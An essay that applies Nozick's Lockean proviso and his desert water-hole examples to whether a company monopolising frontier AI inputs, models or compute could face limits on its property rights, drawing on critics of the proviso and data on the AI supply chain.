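# Monopoly over essential resources: Nozick's desert water hole and frontier AI

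## Ownership, the proviso and the inputs to AI

If one company held the only AI system able to run an economy, could it set any terms it liked? The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave an influential answer to the more general question of what limits ownership has in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He defended private property more firmly than most philosophers have, along with a minimal state that does little beyond protecting people from force and fraud. On this view, an owner may normally charge whatever buyers will pay, or refuse to sell at all. But Nozick made an exception for some cases in which one person owns the whole supply of something others need. For example, the owner of the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes.

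No company controls an economy today, and several sell AI of roughly similar ability. But in March 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described a future in which intelligence is "a utility, like electricity or water" that people buy from the company on a meter, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*. His stated aim is to make AI abundant. *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports from the same talk that OpenAI wants to make AI "too cheap to meter". Altman also said there that capitalism has depended on some balance of power between labor and capital, and that the balance changes once people struggle to outwork a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) considers a worse possibility, that human-level AI radically concentrates the global economy,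 and treats it as a tail risk (an unlikely outcome that would do great damage).

### Three principles of ownership

Nozick (1974) sets out a theory of property with three principles in *Distributive Justice*, a chapter of the same book. The principle of justice in acquisition covers how a person may come to own something that nobody owns yet, which philosophers call appropriation. The principle of justice in transfer covers how a thing may pass from one owner to the next, for example by sale or gift, and rules out theft and fraud. The principle of rectification covers what people must do to repair breaches of the other two. A person gains a right to a thing by appropriating it justly or by getting it in a just transfer from someone who had a right to it. The only other way to gain such a right is through the repair of a past injustice.

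Under this theory, whether a holding is just therefore depends on its history. Nozick's best-known example is the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket to his home games. A million people come in a season, and Chamberlain ends up with $250,000, more than anyone else has. If the fans had a right to their money and handed it over freely, Nozick sees no injustice in the result. By the same reasoning, if a billion customers willingly pay for an AI company's subscriptions, neither the company's fortune nor its market share is in itself unjust. If the company has committed no theft or fraud, any limit on it has to come from the conditions on appropriation.

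*Nozick on Appropriation*, a left-wing critique by G. A. Cohen, argues that every piece of private property either once belonged to nobody or contains materials that did. Buying and selling only pass on existing titles, and people create nothing out of nothing. By that argument, original acquisition matters even for a software company, which appropriates nothing in the way a settler fences a field, because its data centres stand on land and contain silicon and metals that once belonged to nobody. Cohen finds it startling that Nozick introduces the subject as "an additional bit of complexity", because the whole theory rests on it. Nozick declined to work out the details of any of his three principles, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* calls it a serious gap that he never explained why particular acts of acquisition give anyone a right. He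 was more definite about when such acts fail to give one.

### Locke's condition and Nozick's weaker version

The condition comes from the English philosopher John Locke, in the *Second Treatise* of 1689. Locke held that people own their labour and so come to own the unowned things they mix it with, at least where there is "enough, and as good left in common for others". A man who takes a long drink from a river harms nobody, because others still have a whole river of the same water.

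Nozick doubted that mixing labor with something is enough to own it. Someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea does not come to own the sea, and may just have wasted the juice. He kept the condition about other people, but noticed that, read strictly, it seems to rule out permanent property. Imagine people claiming land plot by plot until a latecomer, Z, finds none left. Y, who took the last plot, has left Z worse off, so Y's claim breaks the condition. But then X, who claimed the plot before that, left Y with nothing Y could rightfully claim, so X's claim fails as well. The argument runs back to A, the first person to claim anything, so on this reading no one could ever have gained permanent property.

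Nozick answers this argument by separating two losses that an appropriation can cause. Other people may lose the chance to improve their lot by appropriating something themselves, or they may lose the use of something they previously used freely without owning it. The stringent version of Locke's condition counts both losses unless something makes up for them. The weaker version, which Nozick adopted, counts only the loss of use. This stops the argument at its first step. Z can no longer claim a plot, but Y has not wronged Z if there is still open ground where Z can walk, gather and graze animals. Nozick admitted that the open ground might become crowded as it shrank, and that this too could leave people worse off.

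Philosophers call the result the Lockean proviso, or simply the proviso. Under it, an appropriation gives no permanent right to a thing if it worsens the position of others who can no longer use that thing. Someone whose appropriation would otherwise break the proviso may go ahead if he compensates the others so that, on balance, they are no worse off. The compensation need not be money. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, other benefits that flow from the appropriation count towards it, and only someone who is left worse off overall has a complaint.

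Nozick names two kinds of loss that fall outside the proviso. One is the loss just described, of opportunities to appropriate. The other is the loss a seller suffers when someone else appropriates materials, makes the same product and competes with him. Nozick does not discuss software here, but both exclusions extend easily to AI. A firm that arrives late and finds every good site for a data centre already privately owned has lost an opportunity to appropriate. A translator whose clients move to a cheaper AI service has lost business to a competitor. Neither has a claim under the proviso. Even if AI took over most paid work, the lost wages would not in themselves violate the proviso. The workers would have to show that someone's ownership had kept them from using something they could otherwise have used, and that this had left them worse off.

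### Worse off than what?

Any claim of that kind needs a baseline, the situation with which we compare a person's present position to decide whether an appropriation has made him worse off. Nozick wrote that fixing the baseline "needs more detailed investigation" than he could give, and he never returned to it. He thought it was so low, compared with what a society with private property produces, that the question of whether someone has breached the proviso arises only in a catastrophe or in a situation like a desert island.

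The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests two baselines Nozick may have had in mind: how well a person would have lived if all natural resources had stayed open to everyone, or how well that person would live if they became open again now. Both are close to life without private property. Peter Vallentyne (2011), in *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice*, uses a narrower baseline, which is how well off a person would be if the one resource in question had remained unowned. Vallentyne thinks Nozick made a mistake where he wrote as if the whole system of property were being judged.

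Whether a monopolist's price violates the proviso can depend on which baseline one accepts. Suppose one firm owns every deposit of a mineral that AI chips require, and that Ana, who depends on AI for her living, has a standard of living of 100. The firm raises its price until her standard of living falls to 30. If the baseline is a world without private property, where Ana would live at 10, she is still at three times her baseline and has no complaint under the proviso about losing the other 70. On Vallentyne's reading, the baseline is a world where only the mineral is unowned and the rest of the economy is unchanged. If Ana would live at 80 in that world, the price has pushed her 50 below her baseline, and she does have a complaint.

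Locke and Nozick both give reasons to think the baseline is low. Locke estimated that an acre of enclosed and cultivated land yields ten times as much as an equally rich acre lying waste, then said a hundred times was closer to the truth. He also thought that a king in America lived worse than a day labourer in England. Nozick gives more general reasons to expect that private property leaves even those who own little better off. It puts resources in the hands of people who can use them productively, and lets owners choose which risks to take and what to save for future markets. It also lets people try new ideas without first having to persuade one person or small group, and lets unpopular people look for another employer.

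The last two reasons depend on having many separate owners. An economy with a single supplier of AI, however rich, could still require everyone with a new idea to convince the same small group. That would not breach the proviso, since the baseline is about how well people live, but it would weaken part of Nozick's case that private property will always keep people far above that baseline.

### From the lithography machine to the online service

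To apply these ideas to AI, we need to specify what the company owns. An AI service depends on a long chain of machines, factories, buildings and software, mostly owned by different firms, and a monopoly could in principle form at any link. *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, a paper from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, covers the physical part of the chain.

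A chip calculates with tiny switches called transistors, and the more of them it holds, the more it can do. Lithography machines print the circuit patterns on silicon. The newest chips require machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which only ASML, a Dutch company, has brought to market. The company that designs a chip often doesn't manufacture it. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, owns no factories and pays other companies, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, to make its chips. Its main product is the GPU, a chip first built for video-game graphics, which suits AI because it carries out many calculations at once. Google, Amazon and some other large companies also design chips for their own use. Nvidia has a further advantage in CUDA, the software that AI programs use to run on its chips, which the OECD describes as essentially the industry standard.

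An AI chip's logic, which does the computing, is useless without memory. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, divides a finished chip into this logic, high-bandwidth memory that stores data and feeds it to the logic very fast, and the advanced packaging that joins them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory, while TSMC makes the logic and does the packaging. The scarcest component has changed from packaging, which limited production in late 2024 and early 2025, to memory. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected the memory shortage to last through 2027 and factory capacity for advanced logic to tighten over the next few years. A firm that monopolised one component might therefore control AI production one year and be in a much weaker position two years later.

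Data centres house thousands of the finished chips, networked so that they can work together on one task. They need land, a great deal of electricity and often water for cooling, which in the western United States sometimes comes from supplies that are already scarce. Power matters so much that the industry often measures data centres in megawatts. The computing capacity they provide is called compute. The largest fleets of data centres belong to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which are known as hyperscalers. All of them except Meta are major cloud companies, which rent out part of their capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their compute from hyperscalers and other cloud providers. A company can therefore own a frontier model, one of the most capable in the world, while owning hardly any of the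 machines it runs on.

Developers use compute to train AI models and then to run them. Training is a very large job in which computers process vast amounts of data and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, until it performs well. Running the trained model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference, and it takes computing power every time. Someone who wanted to cut others off from AI could do so by withholding compute at either stage.

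A developer can keep a model's trained parameters (also called weights) private or publish them, and this choice determines who can use the model without asking. Most of the best-known models are available only as an online service. The parameters stay on machines that the developer owns or rents, and customers send requests and receive only the answers. The developer can raise the price, change the model or close an account, and the customer has no copy of the model to run instead. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters for anyone to download. One person's copy does not reduce what is available to others, and the developer cannot recall copies, although a licence may restrict how people may lawfully use them.

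A downloaded model still needs hardware to run. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, according to Epoch AI, so just holding one copy of the model takes four of these chips. Publishing the weights removes the developer's control over who runs the model, but not the control held by the owners of chips and data centres.

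## The only water hole in the desert

A traveller in a desert reaches a water hole several miles ahead of others heading there. It is the only water they can reach and nobody owns it, so he claims all of it. Nozick took this case from the English philosopher Hastings Rashdall, whose essay "The Philosophical Theory of Property" appeared in *Property; its duties and rights* (1913), a collection by Gore, Hobhouse and colleagues.

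The Spectator's *Theories of Property*, a review of the collection, quotes Rashdall's conclusion that only social effects, not any a priori principle, can justify property. On that view the traveller is easy to condemn, because a claim that leaves people to die of thirst has little in its favour. Nozick could not use this argument, because he judged a holding by its history, and the traveller has neither stolen anything nor deceived anyone. Nozick therefore treated the case as an objection to any theory of appropriation that lacks a proviso. While nobody owned the hole, the others were free to drink from it. If the traveller's claim ends that freedom and leaves them worse off, he does not gain the full right that appropriation normally gives.

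On Nozick's account, the traveller never acquired the right to keep dying people from the only water. He rejected the view that the traveller has a full property right which the emergency overrides, because he thought an overridden right leaves some trace behind, and he found none in these cases. He also did not base the claim of the thirsty on their right to life. The novelist Ayn Rand had tried to derive property rights from the right to life, and Nozick replied that a right to life is not a right to whatever one needs to live, since other people may have rights over those things. We first need a theory of property to know whose water it is.

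### The last hole and the castaway

Nozick added a case in which a man owns one water hole among several and all the others dry up. The man's original claim harmed nobody and the drought is not his fault, but he may not charge whatever he likes either. Someone who claims one hole and buys all the rest is under the same restriction.

In another of Nozick's examples, a man owns the only island in an area and a castaway from a shipwreck comes ashore. The owner may not order her off as a trespasser. She could stay on the beach if nobody owned the island, but an unlimited right to exclude people would let the owner force her back into the sea. The owner is not selling anything, so the proviso must limit more than prices. It must also limit the power to keep people out, which is a large part of what owning land normally means. The case also helps show what counts as a total supply, because the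 world has plenty of dry land but the castaway can reach only the island.

### Four conditions

Nozick never wrote his test out as a list, but we can extract four conditions from the examples:

1. People need the thing, and have no substitute for it.
2. One holder, or a group acting together, has the total supply that those people can reach.
3. Someone's ownership takes away a use of the thing that they would otherwise have had.
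4. They end up below the baseline.

Nozick's examples always involve extreme need. Josh Milburn points out in *The demandingness of Nozick's 'Lockean' proviso* that Nozick wrote about all the drinkable water in the world, the water holes in a desert and the only island within reach, when he could have chosen all the world's emeralds or its most beautiful beaches.

The second condition covers owners who act together, because Nozick said that an owner may not use his holding, alone or in coordination with others, to push people below the baseline. If two people own the only two holes and agree to turn everyone away, the travellers are no better off than with one owner. Milburn also considers owners who have not coordinated. Suppose Smith's and Jones's separate holdings together put Adams below his baseline, though neither would do so alone, and £10,000 would bring him back up to it. Milburn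 argues that both holdings are legitimate if anyone, even a stranger, pays Adams the £10,000, and that both are unjust if nobody does.

The third condition exempts a researcher who makes a drug from ordinary chemicals and refuses to sell it, because the patients have not lost the use of anything they would otherwise have had. The fourth exempts a sole owner who lets everyone drink.

To write the test as a formula, take a resource R that someone owns and a person *i* who does not own it. Let P(*i*) be how well off *i* is under that ownership, counting any compensation and other benefits that flow from it. Let B(*i*) be how well off *i* would be at the baseline. Then:

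> A breach exists if at least one person *i* has P(*i*) < B(*i*) because *i* can no longer use R.

Suppose that if nobody owned the hole, Lena would drink, reach the next town and live with a well-being score of 40. If the owner turns her away and she dies, a score of 0, losing the water has left her 40 below that baseline, and he has breached the proviso. If he instead lets her drink in return for an hour's work, and his care keeps the water cleaner, so that she ends up at 42, she has no complaint. Ines, who sells dates to travellers near the hole, falls from 40 to 30 when the owner opens a cheaper stall. She is also below her baseline, but the owner has not breached the proviso, because she lost business to a competitor and can still drink.

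The formula contains only the third and fourth conditions. Need and total supply matter because they explain how losing one thing could leave someone so badly off. If Lena could get water from another hole an hour away, losing this one would hardly take her below a baseline as low as Nozick's. Need matters less on Vallentyne's reading, where only the one resource is unowned. Someone who wants an emerald when one person owns them all would be better off if emeralds were free for the taking, so they would have a complaint. Milburn counts this against Vallentyne's reading because Nozick's own examples are all matters of life and death.

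Each of the four conditions would raise a separate question of fact about a company that controlled AI. The company might own every frontier model while people could live well without one, or people might depend on AI but be able to get it from a dozen suppliers. Neither situation would meet all four conditions.

### What the formula leaves open

In *When 'Enough and as Good' is Not Good Enough*, Spafford (2023) borrows the philosopher Daniel Attas's list of five things that anyone applying a "no worse off" rule must specify: the respect in which people must be no worse off, what must not make them worse off (a single act of appropriation, say, or a whole system of property), which people count, what to compare their position with, and how long the result must hold.

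Nozick's examples partly settle whom the Lockean proviso protects and when it applies. In Rashdall's case, the first traveller claims the water before the others arrive, so the proviso must protect people who are not yet there. In the case where a water hole later becomes the last one, the owner's original claim harms nobody, so the proviso must continue to apply for as long as the ownership lasts.

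To apply the proviso, we have to compare the third traveller's position with one in which nobody owns the hole, not with what would have happened if the first traveller hadn't claimed it. Suppose the second traveller would have claimed the whole hole instead. The third would then have gone thirsty anyway, so by the latter comparison the first traveller has made her no worse off. Any monopolist could escape the proviso by pointing to a rival who would have done the same.

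It is less clear in what respect people must be no worse off. Nozick seems to have meant how well they live. By that measure, an owner who gives every traveller free water does nothing wrong, even if he could stop at any time. Bas van der Vossen, whose proposal Spafford examines, would instead ask whether people depend on someone else's choice to exercise their rights, particularly the right to acquire property. If one person owned everything, latecomers could acquire property only if he agreed, however kind he was. If many employers competed for workers, no single employer's refusal would stop latecomers from acquiring property, and van der Vossen thinks the proviso would then be met even if every natural resource had an owner.

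Spafford replies that competition does not remove the dependence. Suppose X claims some of the land, Y claims the rest, and both would hire Z, who arrives last. If X decided not to hire Z, Z would depend entirely on Y, and Y's claim would break van der Vossen's rule. Whether Y can own anything therefore depends on what X chooses, so X's claim makes Y dependent and breaks the rule as well. Adding another initial owner does not solve the problem. Spafford concludes that the rule requires early owners to leave each latecomer an equal share. That is far more than Nozick wanted to grant, so his defenders have a reason to keep judging claims by how well people live, and to accept that a generous monopolist passes the test.

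### The owner who kept the hole from drying up

In a footnote to the case of the last water hole, Nozick wrote that the situation would be different if the hole survived because of "special precautions" its owner took. He didn't explain why, but the formula suggests a reason. Without the precautions, this hole would have dried up like the rest, and the neighbours would have had no water. Their baseline is therefore a desert without water, and the owner cannot make them worse off than that by keeping his hole to himself.

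The difficulty is that there are three situations to compare, not two. The numbers here are only for illustration:

| Situation | State of the hole | A neighbour's position |
|---|---|---|
| There is no owner | Dry | 0 |
| An owner saves the hole and claims it | Full, but he controls it | 20 |
| The same man saves the hole and does not claim it | Full and open to all | 50 |

Nozick's footnote compares the neighbours' 20 with the 0 they would have without the man. But the question is whether he may claim the hole, and a world without him does not seem relevant to that. If he were there but had no claim, the neighbours would have 50, so his claim makes them worse off. It is also hard to know what would have happened without him. Someone else might have looked after the hole, or a deep spring might have kept it full whatever anyone did.

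One reply is that the owner might never have done the work without the claim. People often look after a thing because it is theirs, and if he lined and covered the hole only because he owned it, then without his claim it would have dried up and left the neighbours at 0, not 50. If he would have saved the hole anyway, Nozick can still appeal to the case of the drug researcher. Patients would be better off if the researcher made the drug and gave it away, but Nozick did not think this gave them a complaint, because a person who creates a benefit does not deprive others by keeping it. Anyone who sets the baseline for the water hole at 50 has to explain why patients cannot make the same demand of the researcher.

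I think this reply works only if the hole would have failed without an owner. A man who fences off a hole also stops everyone else from looking after it. If the neighbours would have covered it themselves, they would have had water without his claim, and his precautions should not cancel their complaint. The survival of his supply also doesn't prove that he took precautions. Makovi (2015), in *The "Self-Defeating Morality" of the Lockean Proviso*, imagines ten people and fifty fruit trees, of which a plague kills more than forty. He reasons that if only some owners' trees survive, those owners apparently took special precautions, which frees them from any duty to the rest. But a plague can miss a tree by luck, just as a drought can miss a hole, and the owner in Nozick's main example was merely lucky.

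### Critics who reject the proviso

Some libertarians think someone who takes an unowned resource owes latecomers nothing. Stephan Kinsella argues in *Down With the Lockean Proviso* that only a thing's owner has grounds to object when someone else uses it, so nobody has grounds to complain when a person takes something unowned. He says anyone who objects later is claiming to own the thing, and the first user has the better claim. Following the philosopher David Schmidtz, he adds that latecomers gain from what earlier owners have built.

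But the thirsty traveller objects to the first traveller stopping her from drinking. She does not have to claim that she owns the hole or object to his drinking from it. On Spafford's account, appropriation takes away the moral permission to use the resource that everyone had while it was unowned. The first traveller has placed a new duty on her without her agreement, and she can reasonably ask him to justify it. Latecomers may well gain in general, but this does not help one who dies of thirst beside the hole.

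Makovi also mentions an argument by the philosopher Edward Feser. Feser argues that people who already drink from a shared water hole have rights of use that amount to partial ownership, so anyone who takes it over and shuts them out violates their property rights. This explains many real cases without a proviso. But it doesn't cover Rashdall's travellers, who are still several miles away and have never used the hole.

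Kinsella also cites Tibor Machan, who fears that if need can limit the right to property, it can also limit the right to life, and others could then conscript a person's labour. Nozick's version gives some protection against this because it restricts claims over things that were once open to everyone, which nobody's labour ever was. By his reasoning, the only surgeon able to perform an operation does not breach the proviso by having a skill that others need.

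Even readers who like Nozick disagree about how widely the rule applies. In a comment under Kinsella's post, Aeon Skoble suggests that it applies only in a hypothetical state of nature, since in the real world people create new things or trade for them. Richard Garner answers that Nozick also thought the rule might prevent someone from buying up the land around a person's house to trap him inside. The examples of the last hole and the bought-up water supply support Garner, because in both the land already has owners.

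### Does the rule defeat its own purpose?

Makovi's main argument is about Locke's original condition, that anyone who appropriates something must leave enough and as good for others. He starts from the economist Harold Demsetz's account of hunting among Native Americans. Before the fur trade, one person's hunting made so little difference to anyone else that there was no point in dividing up the right to hunt. The trade made furs more valuable, so people hunted much more and left less for others. Property rights then began to develop. Makovi concludes that people have a reason to create property only when something is scarce. But once it is scarce, nobody can take some and leave enough for everyone else, so Locke's condition rules out property just when it becomes useful. Makovi calls the condition self-defeating, the philosopher Derek Parfit's term for a moral theory that causes its own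 aims to be achieved less well.

Makovi accepts that this does not refute Nozick, whose proviso concerns how well off people are, not how much of the resource is left. Someone can take the last plot of land and still leave everyone better off. But Makovi also objects that nobody can scientifically measure how well off people are, and the proviso would require such measurements for everyone in the region. He adds that owners would never know when a distant disaster might limit their rights, so they would invest less and use up resources faster. He also argues that if nobody could own the only well in a desert, people would overuse it until it failed.

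The measurement objection has some force for small losses, but Nozick's baseline is so low that only very large losses count, and we can compare drinking with dying of thirst without a precise scale. The formula also compares each person's position only with what it would otherwise have been, so we never have to decide whether Lena's thirst is worse than Omar's. Makovi reports another reply, from the philosopher Eric Mack, that courts often make reasonable guesses about damages. Makovi answers that a broken window affects one person, while an appropriation may affect everyone nearby. That is a fair point about ordinary appropriations, but when a desert has only one water hole, we can usually tell who is going without water.

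Uncertainty is a more serious problem, and the footnote about precautions partly solves it. An owner who protects his hole against drought keeps his full rights when the others dry up, so he has more reason to look after it. Makovi also discusses Jason Brennan's comparison of the proviso to the reasons for choosing the rules of a sport. Those reasons guide the people who write the rules, but the umpire enforces only the rules. On this reading, owners would face no surprises, but the thirsty would have no claim against the last owner unless the rules already gave them one. A law could do this by stating in advance that anyone left with the only water must let others drink. Owners would know about this limit when they bought a hole, as they know about many other conditions on owning land.

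Nozick said that nobody may appropriate the only water hole and then charge what he likes, but an owner who compensates the others can keep it. That owner could fence the hole, ration the water and keep animals from fouling it, as long as nobody falls below the baseline. The worry about overuse therefore seems to rest on misreading Nozick as forbidding anyone to own the hole.

Makovi suggests that sharing the water could instead be a moral duty that nobody may enforce. A kind owner would then behave much as Nozick wants, but if an unkind owner refused, the travellers would have to respect his property and die.

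### People who gain little from private property

Milburn agrees with Nozick that the baseline is a world without any private property, and that few people in modern economies live below it. But he points out that the test applies to each individual. A society can gain enormously from private property while one person in it loses, and that person still has a complaint, whatever the average gain. Nozick reasoned similarly about the French socialist Charles Fourier, who wanted society to guarantee everyone a minimum because civilisation had taken away the freedom to gather, pasture and hunt. Nozick replied that only people for whom civilisation was a net loss, if there were any, could claim compensation.

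Milburn thinks wild animals are in that position. He assumes that some animals have rights, and argues that most wild ones gain nothing from private property, so even a modest harm can put them below the baseline. If a company buys a wood and clears it, the animals there lose their home, and money cannot compensate them. The company would have to improve another part of the wood or move them somewhere suitable, at considerable expense. Milburn makes a similar argument about Kiribati, a Pacific state threatened by rising seas. Its people have already gained from private property, so passage to another country and access to the benefits of property there would probably be enough to compensate them. But each of its native warblers would need a better home than its old one, to make up for the stress of the move. Milburn argues that if nobody provided this, every holding that contributes to climate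 change would be unjust, including a car that someone drives regularly.

The best reply to the Kiribati argument is that the proviso covers only the loss of use. Nozick said that it "does not encompass other modes" of making people worse off. The islanders would lose their land to the sea, not because they are barred from using cars that other people own. They may have a strong complaint about the damage, but not one under the proviso. This reply does not work for the wood, where the animals lose the use of what the company bought. To resist Milburn there, one has to deny that the animals have rights or show that they have gained more from private property than he thinks.

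Milburn's argument also faces a problem about identity. A world without private property would have had such a different history that none of us would exist in it, so it makes little sense to ask how well a particular person would live there. He suggests comparing each person with someone similar enough in that world. This comparison seems good enough for a thirsty traveller, since anyone like her would need water too.

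The part of Milburn's argument about individuals also applies to people. A person with no savings, no land and no work anyone will pay for may gain very little from private property, and so already live close to the baseline. For that person, losing the use of one more thing could be enough to breach the proviso, even in a very rich economy.

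## Things found and things made

Even someone who lives close to the baseline can only lose the use of something that would have existed without its owner. An AI company can say that it built its model rather than finding it, as someone might find a water hole in a desert. If the company had never existed, its customers would not have had that model to use. Nozick accepted this kind of answer in several cases, and those cases are the part of his theory most favourable to AI companies.

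### From the drug to the patent

Nozick's drug researcher has the total supply of something patients need, but he does not breach the proviso, because he took only ordinary chemicals and plenty remain for everyone else. Someone who bought his whole stock of the drug would not breach it either. Nozick compares the researcher to the only surgeon able to perform a certain operation, who eats ordinary food to stay alive and have the energy to work, without making his patients worse off.

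Nozick concluded that the proviso concerns how people come to lack something, regardless of the final distribution. For example, two men might each control the only cure for a fever in their own valley, one because he fenced off a spring whose water cures it and the other because he developed a cure in a laboratory. The sick would be equally badly off in both valleys, but only those who could have drunk from the spring would have a complaint under the proviso.

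Nozick placed one case between the drug and the water hole. A man finds a new substance in an out-of-the-way place, discovers that it treats a disease and takes all of it. At first nobody is worse off, since nobody else would have come across it. As time passes, it becomes more likely that someone would have, and Nozick thought this might limit the finder's rights, such as his right to leave the substance to his heirs. If there is a 10% chance each year that another person would have found the place, the chance that someone would have found it is 52% after seven years and 96% after thirty. An heir who takes over after thirty years can hardly claim that people would still lack the substance without the finder.

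Nozick reasoned similarly about patents. A patent stops other people from making or selling an invention, even if they think of it independently. Most people lose nothing if the invention would not exist without the inventor, but a second inventor loses the use of his own idea. Nozick would therefore let independent inventors use and sell what they invent, though they might have to prove that they did not copy. He recognized that this would often be hard to prove, because few people try to reinvent something they already know about. So he suggested that a patent should last roughly as long as independent discovery would have taken if nobody had known of the invention.

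Lambrecht (2015), in *On water drinkers and magical springs*, points out that a time limit on patents does not help someone who makes the same invention before the limit runs out. Darwin and Wallace developed almost the same theory of natural selection, and Bell and Gray filed patent applications for the telephone on the same day. Lambrecht adds that even an inventor who succeeds in proving independent discovery is worse off for having had to prove it. The legal scholar Mark Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, treats near-simultaneous invention as normal. He thinks inventions that really do have only one inventor often result from an accident or an experimental error. If he is right, Nozick's rule would give most patents a very short life.

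The rule may also reach further than Nozick intended. C4SIF's *Nozick on Intellectual Property* (2026) quotes Otto Lehto, who finds the time limit "somewhat ad hoc" and notes that, by the same reasoning, time limits could apply to physical property. If others would have dug a well by now, perhaps the digger's title to it should weaken too. C4SIF, a site hostile to patents, treats this as a reason to reject Nozick's support for patents. But anyone who accepts the remote-substance case has already accepted this kind of limit on a physical thing.

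### Does finding water create it?

The economist Israel Kirzner was more generous to discoverers than Nozick was. In *Entrepreneurship, Entitlement, and Economic Justice* (1978), he argued that someone who discovers a resource in effect creates it, and that creators are entitled to what they create. The economist Charles Baird explains the reasoning in FEE's *Book Review* (1990), where he discusses a later book by Kirzner. Before anyone can claim an unowned thing, someone has to notice that it is worth claiming. Until then it is not available to anyone, because people do not know they are missing it. The person who notices it and takes it therefore leaves others with no less than they had, so Locke's condition becomes irrelevant.

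Kirzner called this the finders-keepers rule. He held that if a group of people are in a desert, the first to find a water hole should have full property rights in the water. Vallentyne writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Libertarianism* that he believes Kirzner's argument fails, but does not argue the point there.

The natural reply is that finding water does not create it. The water was already in the ground, and a traveller an hour behind would have found it too. Kirzner is right that an undiscovered hole is no use to anyone, but this only shows that the others lose nothing until the time they would have arrived, when they lose the water. Unlike the finders-keepers rule, Nozick's treatment of the remote substance accounts for this delay.

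The rule is more convincing when the discovery is a new way of using things. Candela's *The Entrepreneurial Justice of the Market Process* gives the example of Malcom McLean, who made container shipping a business. Ships, trucks, cranes and containers had existed for decades, but McLean saw how to link them so that a crane could move a whole container from a ship to a truck. Candela argues that McLean was entitled to the profit. We can agree without giving him a right to stop other shipping companies from using containers. The owner of the water hole wants a right to keep others away, which is much more than a reward for a discovery.

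A model fits Kirzner's idea of creation better than water does, because training produces parameters that did not exist before. But in *Free-Market Ammunition*, a review of Kirzner in *Reason*, the economist Leland Yeager reports an objection that applies to made things as well. The economist James Buchanan had argued against Nozick that an entrepreneur's opportunity usually depends on the technical knowledge, wealth and working markets that a whole society has built up. Yeager thinks Kirzner does not fully answer this, and that reasoning about entitlement alone cannot settle who deserves the gains.

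### Where a trained model falls

Lambrecht quotes the economist J. B. Clark, who compared an inventor to someone who magically makes springs flow in the desert. Such a person's gains "consist in something which no one loses". An AI company can say the same of its model. Nobody had the model's parameters before the company trained them, and a rival with enough money can buy chips, rent data centres and train its own model, as several have done.

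This argument assumes that the inputs are easy to get, like the researcher's chemicals, but in 2026 they are not. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that hyperscalers would make $770 billion in capital investments that year. It also reported an estimate that the world's capacity to produce tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold.

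But scarcity alone does not defeat the company's argument, because chips are made too. Nvidia, TSMC and ASML could each make the same argument as the drug researcher. Nozick also held that someone who buys the whole supply of the drug does not breach the proviso, so on a literal reading a company could buy every AI chip without breaching it. The objection about scarce inputs is stronger for things that nobody made, such as land, metal ores and water. A company that took the last sites where anyone could build a large data centre would have a weaker defence than one that bought the last chips.

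Other people wrote the text that models learn from. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes training sets of trillions of tokens, drawn from web pages, digitised books and computer code. According to *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026), most of a model's value comes from this material, and the work done inside AI companies is incidental by comparison. The paper notes that the companies all reuse the same basic public datasets. It also quotes a legal filing in which OpenAI said it would be impossible to train leading models without copyrighted material.

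The model would not exist without both the company and the writers, which is a good reason to doubt that the company deserves all the credit. This does less to show a breach of the proviso, which depends on whether people have lost the use of something. A novelist whose book helped to train a model can still read the book, sell it and let a rival company train on it. If the company had no right to copy the book, the complaint belongs under Nozick's principles of transfer and rectification. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that in June 2025 a federal court in California found that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use. The proviso would become relevant if a company obtained exclusive control of text that others had been free to use.

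Lambrecht objects more directly to the maker's defence. A creator might have made the work without a right to exclude others, just as the man might have saved his water hole without owning it. Lambrecht imagines three kinds of creator. A self-interested one creates only if she can have an exclusive right, an altruistic one creates and never claims the right, and an opportunistic one would create anyway but claims the right if the law offers it. The opportunist's claim deprives others, because without it they could have used the work.

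Some AI companies train expensive models and then publish the weights, so at least some capable models would exist even if no company could keep its weights to itself. The best models might not, because a company might spend far less on training if it expected to give the result away. Lambrecht thinks it would be odd for the proviso to depend on each creator's motives, and would rather judge the whole system of intellectual property. But Vallentyne thinks Nozick's theory should judge particular acts of appropriation, which requires asking what the particular company would have done if it couldn't keep its weights to itself.

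Lambrecht's own baseline, a world without intellectual property, favors AI companies more than it first appears to. In that world, everyone may use any published work they can obtain, but nobody has a right of access, so an author may keep a manuscript unpublished, much as a company may keep its model weights on its own machines.

### How long before someone else gets there?

To apply Nozick's patent rule to AI, we need to estimate how long others would take to match a leading model. The time it takes for an open-weight model to match it gives a rough estimate. Once people can download an equally capable model, they no longer depend on the first company for that level of ability, although they still need hardware.

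Epoch AI found that, since January 2026, the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on an index that combines many tests. Its earlier measurement put the lag at three months, or about 7 points. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of 4.4 months, based on how long a task models can complete, measured by the time the task would take a person.

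The newest figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), published on December 3. For each open-weight model, Raschka counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score on September 1. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on December 1.

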